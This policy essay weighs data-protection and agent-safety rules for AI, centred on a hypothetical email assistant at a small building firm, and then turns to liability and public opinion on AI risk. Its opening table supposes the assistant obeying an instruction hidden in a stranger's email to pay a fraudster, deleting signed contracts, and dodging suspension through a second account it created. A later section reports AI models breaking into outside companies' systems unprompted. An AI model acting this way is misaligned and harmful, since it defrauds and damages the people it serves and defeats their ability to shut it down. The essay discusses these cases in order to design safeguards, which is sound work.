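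### One assistant under two sets of rules

Suppose a building firm with 40 employees gives an AI assistant access to its email. The assistant can read every message, reply to customers, pay invoices and tidy the mailbox. The table lists six things that could go wrong. "Data rules" require consent and notice, and limit how companies use personal information. "Agent rules" require tests before release, incident reports and a power to shut systems down.

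| What happens | Would data rules help? | Would agent rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's developer trains its next model on the firm's emails | Yes | No, the assistant is working as intended |
| A manager has the assistant rank employees by the tone of their emails | Yes | No, a person gave the order |
| The assistant sends an employee's sick note to a customer | Yes | Partly, if tests reveal the problem |
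| The assistant deletes a folder of signed contracts to save space | Only for personal details in the contracts | Partly, if tests reveal the problem |
| The assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a stranger's email and pays a fraudster | Very little | Partly, if testers try such tricks |
| The firm suspends the assistant, but it keeps working through a second account it has created | Very little | Yes |

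Consent works poorly even for the problems that data rules cover. The firm can accept the developer's terms, but a customer who writes about a leaking roof has never dealt with the developer. Limits on data use protect that customer better because they apply whether or not anyone reads a notice. However, they are only as strict as the purpose the firm declares, and a purpose such as "handling the firm's email" would permit almost anything. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), an account of early guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that organizations may be tempted to define purposes too broadly or give agents unlimited access to data.

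European data law also restricts automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If the firm let the assistant dismiss an employee because of the tone of her emails, she could contest the decision. It is harder to say whether the law covers the deleted contracts. According to PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI*, Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, recognizes a broader group of automated actions that may fall below the legal threshold but are still risky. These include deleting data, entering into contracts and sending messages to third parties, which is much of what an email assistant does.

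Rules for agents have different gaps. Before release, a developer can test whether a model tries to keep working after someone suspends it. But the developer can't test it in every firm's mailbox, and whether it deletes a firm's contracts may depend on how that firm set it up. Incident reports could warn other firms, but only if the law covers small incidents. California's law is aimed at catastrophes, so it would not cover one builder's lost contracts. But if a law covered every misdirected email, the regulator might receive more reports than it could review.

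A government order to shut the model down would stop it for every customer, which is out of proportion to a lost folder. The firm mainly needs its own off switch, though that won't recover the contracts or the money either.

Agent rules also do little about a perfectly obedient assistant, which could pass every test of human control and still be very useful to a manager who wants to spy on employees.

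### Measures that reduce both dangers

Limiting the assistant's access helps with most of the problems in the table. If it can't open the personnel folder, it can't send anyone's sick note to a customer, and if it can't delete files, it can't delete the contracts.

The AEPD suggests a "Rule of 2" for deciding how much access is too much. As Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* explains, a system should never do all of the following at once:

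- process input that nobody controls
- access sensitive information
- act autonomously

The builder's assistant breaks this rule because strangers can email it, the mailbox contains sick notes, and it can pay invoices unasked. The firm could comply by having a person approve each action. That would probably have stopped the payment to the fraudster, but it would use up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, and an employee who has to approve 200 actions a day may stop reading them.

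Activity records show what the assistant read, sent and deleted, and on whose instructions. The firm can use them to find out whose data leaked and how the second account was created. But a complete record of the mailbox is a new store of personal data, and a manager could use it to monitor employees. A law that requires such records therefore also needs to limit who can see them and how long the firm keeps them.

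Outside audits are useful for both purposes if the auditor looks for both problems. An auditor who checks only consent forms will miss the second account, and one who checks only the off switch will miss the developer's use of the emails.

Businesses seem to want both kinds of protection. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that nearly all the business owners and executives surveyed wanted AI providers to disclose how they use customer data, and that 86% thought full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. A legislator could therefore support access limits and audits without first deciding whether AI is more like a data collector or an agent.

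### Does calling AI an agent let companies off?

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about $812.

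Critics of describing AI as an agent fear that more companies will argue, as Air Canada in effect did about its chatbot, that an AI system is responsible for its own actions. If people think of AI as something that acts for itself, they may blame the machine instead of the company behind it. A machine has no money, so the victim could go uncompensated.

Experiments support the first part of this argument. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art*, people who read about an AI artist held the AI more responsible than did those who read about the same technology as an artist's tool. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described an AI system that hacks bank accounts and asked people to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking, the average blame rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI.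 When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose its own goal.

The evidence that companies escape blame is weaker. Carro and Lagnado added the developer to two versions of the story. Participants blamed the developer about equally whether the user or the AI had chosen the hacking. Including the developer mainly reduced the blame on the user. But the developer had behaved badly in both versions, ignoring worrying security tests in one and running none in the other. The results may not apply to a developer who took reasonable care.

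Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested how wording affects the responsibility people assign to an AI company. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose advice put people in hospital. In the agent wording, the chatbot "made an error". In the tool wording, the company had designed the chatbot, and the dangerous recommendation "was generated". On average, students rated the company's responsibility at 72 out of 100 with the agent wording and 69 with the tool wording, so the averages don't suggest that agent wording protected the company. In a statistical model that accounted for students' experience with AI, agent wording did reduce the company's responsibility, but this is weak evidence because the effect appears only in the model.

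Participants in both experiments rated each party separately, so they could blame the machine without blaming the company any less. When a jury divides fault, however, the shares must add up to 100%. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four cases, one of which was about an AI system that deleted a business's data.

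About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first". The researchers then told all of them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

In a case about a leaked manuscript, one participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After learning that the AI could not be at fault, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Many US states reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault. On a loss of $100,000, the victim could have recovered up to $90,000 under the first division if the company had covered the AI's share, but only up to $75,000 under the second division.

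In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of the fault to the victim or the user. Part of this shift is arithmetic, since removing one party raises the others' percentages even if their relative shares stay the same. In 27% of the answers, the victim or user gained a larger share than this effect would explain.

The study had no comparison group that divided the fault twice without hearing about the law, so some participants may simply have reconsidered. Real verdicts can't settle the question because AI is never listed as a party. The study also doesn't clearly connect the problem to mental models. Participants who thought of the AI they use every day as more human-like assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the cases, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

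### Some systems do act on their own

Avoiding agent language also has a drawback. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems without anyone telling them to. Under a law that treated such models purely as tools, investigators would look for the person who misused them and might find only an engineer running a test. Nguyen and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the tendency to put too much responsibility on the nearest human operator. The builder's office manager, who only asked the assistant to tidy the mailbox, could get too much of the blame when the contracts disappear.

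A legislature can also accept that AI acts for itself and still hold companies liable for the harm it causes. Employees have far more autonomy than any email assistant, yet courts generally hold employers responsible for harm their employees do at work. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the law could treat AI the same way, by adding the machine's share of the fault to the company's. Legislatures could instead treat AI as a product under strict liability, so that victims don't have to prove the company was careless. The EU's strict liability rules apply to AI products released from December 9, 2026. No US state has such a rule for AI.

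California chose a narrower solution. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions the Air Canada case but says that no defendant had yet used this defense successfully. The law therefore guards against a predicted problem more than an existing one.

TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that companies could not present any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to AGORA's *California AB 316*, the final law lets defendants present evidence on what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether someone else was at fault. A company can therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted what its AI would do. That argument may work better the more independently an AI system acts, so the law does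 not fully prevent companies from avoiding liability in the way critics worry about.

### Should lawmakers follow the public or the experts?

The democratic argument for following public concerns is that people can lose their jobs, their privacy or possibly their lives because of decisions about AI, so they should have a say in which dangers government deals with first. They also know things that experts may not. Someone wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, for example, learns how police use the software, which its engineers may never see. And technical knowledge can't determine how much privacy people should give up for convenience.

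Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. It also reports on a proposal for a permanent citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen at random to study AI and advise the government.

The argument for expert judgment is strongest for dangers that nobody has experienced, such as an AI catastrophe. Voters can learn from a data breach and demand a better law, but they might not be able to do so after a permanent loss of control over AI. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whom the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, predicts that waiting for concrete harm from the most advanced AI will almost certainly mean regulating too late. Lawmakers can't safely wait to test this prediction.

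Lawmakers who follow public priorities could also take a long time to address loss of control. The Foundation for American Innovation essay says that when voters choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control is the greater worry, they lean toward economic disruption.

Experts don't give lawmakers a single answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5%, but the average was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures. Even if every researcher had said 5%, legislators would still have to decide whether that risk justified delaying new medicines, a question on which AI researchers have no special authority.

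It therefore makes sense for lawmakers to rely on experts to judge how likely a danger is and whether a safety test works, and on the public to judge how much risk is acceptable. In practice, these judgments are hard to separate. Experts make a value judgment when they choose which risks to study, and AI companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models. Lawmakers can at least ask experts to explain their reasoning to people who have no stake in the industry.

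### How views change with information

Deliberative polls are one way to combine the two. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, researchers survey a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider an issue, and survey them again. On many subjects, average opinions change substantially.

Which way people's views of AI shift seems to depend on what they hear. In early 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lottery spent three weekends discussing AI. Missions Publiques reports that their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, while worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell further, from 2.9 to 1.5. The panel had seen demonstrations of 15 uses of AI, in areas such as health and defense, but the organizers deliberately left out how the technology works.

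In March 2026, Nate Soares, who argues that advanced AI could kill everyone, gave a short talk at Harvard and then answered questions and counterarguments. Among the 89 audience members who completed surveys before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

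Soares also co-wrote the paper, and people who attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are hardly typical. The Belgian results have a similar weakness, since demonstrations of useful products may make people like AI more. Neither result shows what a fully informed public would think, because there is no neutral amount of information to give people about medical AI or extinction.

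EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) comes closest to comparing privacy with loss of control. It describes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, who were almost equally concerned about the two risks but gave privacy higher priority. When they rated each problem separately, 65% were very or extremely concerned about privacy and 63% about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. When they could choose only two priorities for Swiss policy, privacy received 36% of all choices and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21%. About one in ten recipients responded, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole region.

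Forty of the respondents then met for four days in November 2025. They called AI a "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on its ability to make decisions on its own. Yet their detailed proposals were mostly about education, jobs, copyright, data protection and cybercrime, and none included tests of advanced models before release or a power to shut them down. On average, they said they had come to see AI more favorably, even though they wanted it kept under firm control.

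Participants in a deliberation on AI agents also cared about both privacy and control. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that 503 people in the United States and India were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks. They became more open to it if agents came with safeguards for privacy or user control, such as asking for approval before completing an action. The forum, which companies including Meta and Microsoft helped organize, focused on how people want to use agents, so it provides little evidence about whether people would accept the risk of an agent that ignores its user.

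These projects would be more convincing with a comparison group, since news can change opinions on AI within weeks. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes Stanford's October 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI law, which compared 202 people nationally who deliberated with 273 who did not. But that law covered software that makes decisions on matters such as jobs and housing, so the project can't show how informed citizens would rank loss of control.

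### Have the wrong priorities caused harm?

Some harms that lawmakers might have prevented have already happened. Police have arrested innocent people because of facial recognition, and AI models have broken into companies' computers. But none of these studies measured whether a mismatch between lawmakers' priorities and the actual risks led to harm.

The break-ins of 2026 show why it is hard to attribute harm to lawmakers' priorities. One could blame Congress's priorities, since it had passed no law on loss of control, but the break-ins happened even though California's law on advanced AI was already in force. They don't prove the California law useless, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without it. A law can also fail because it is badly written or unenforced, even if legislators chose the right problem.

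Too much attention to a risk could also do harm. If a license requirement delayed an AI system that detects cancer, some patients might die as a result, and they would be much harder to identify than the victims of a data breach.
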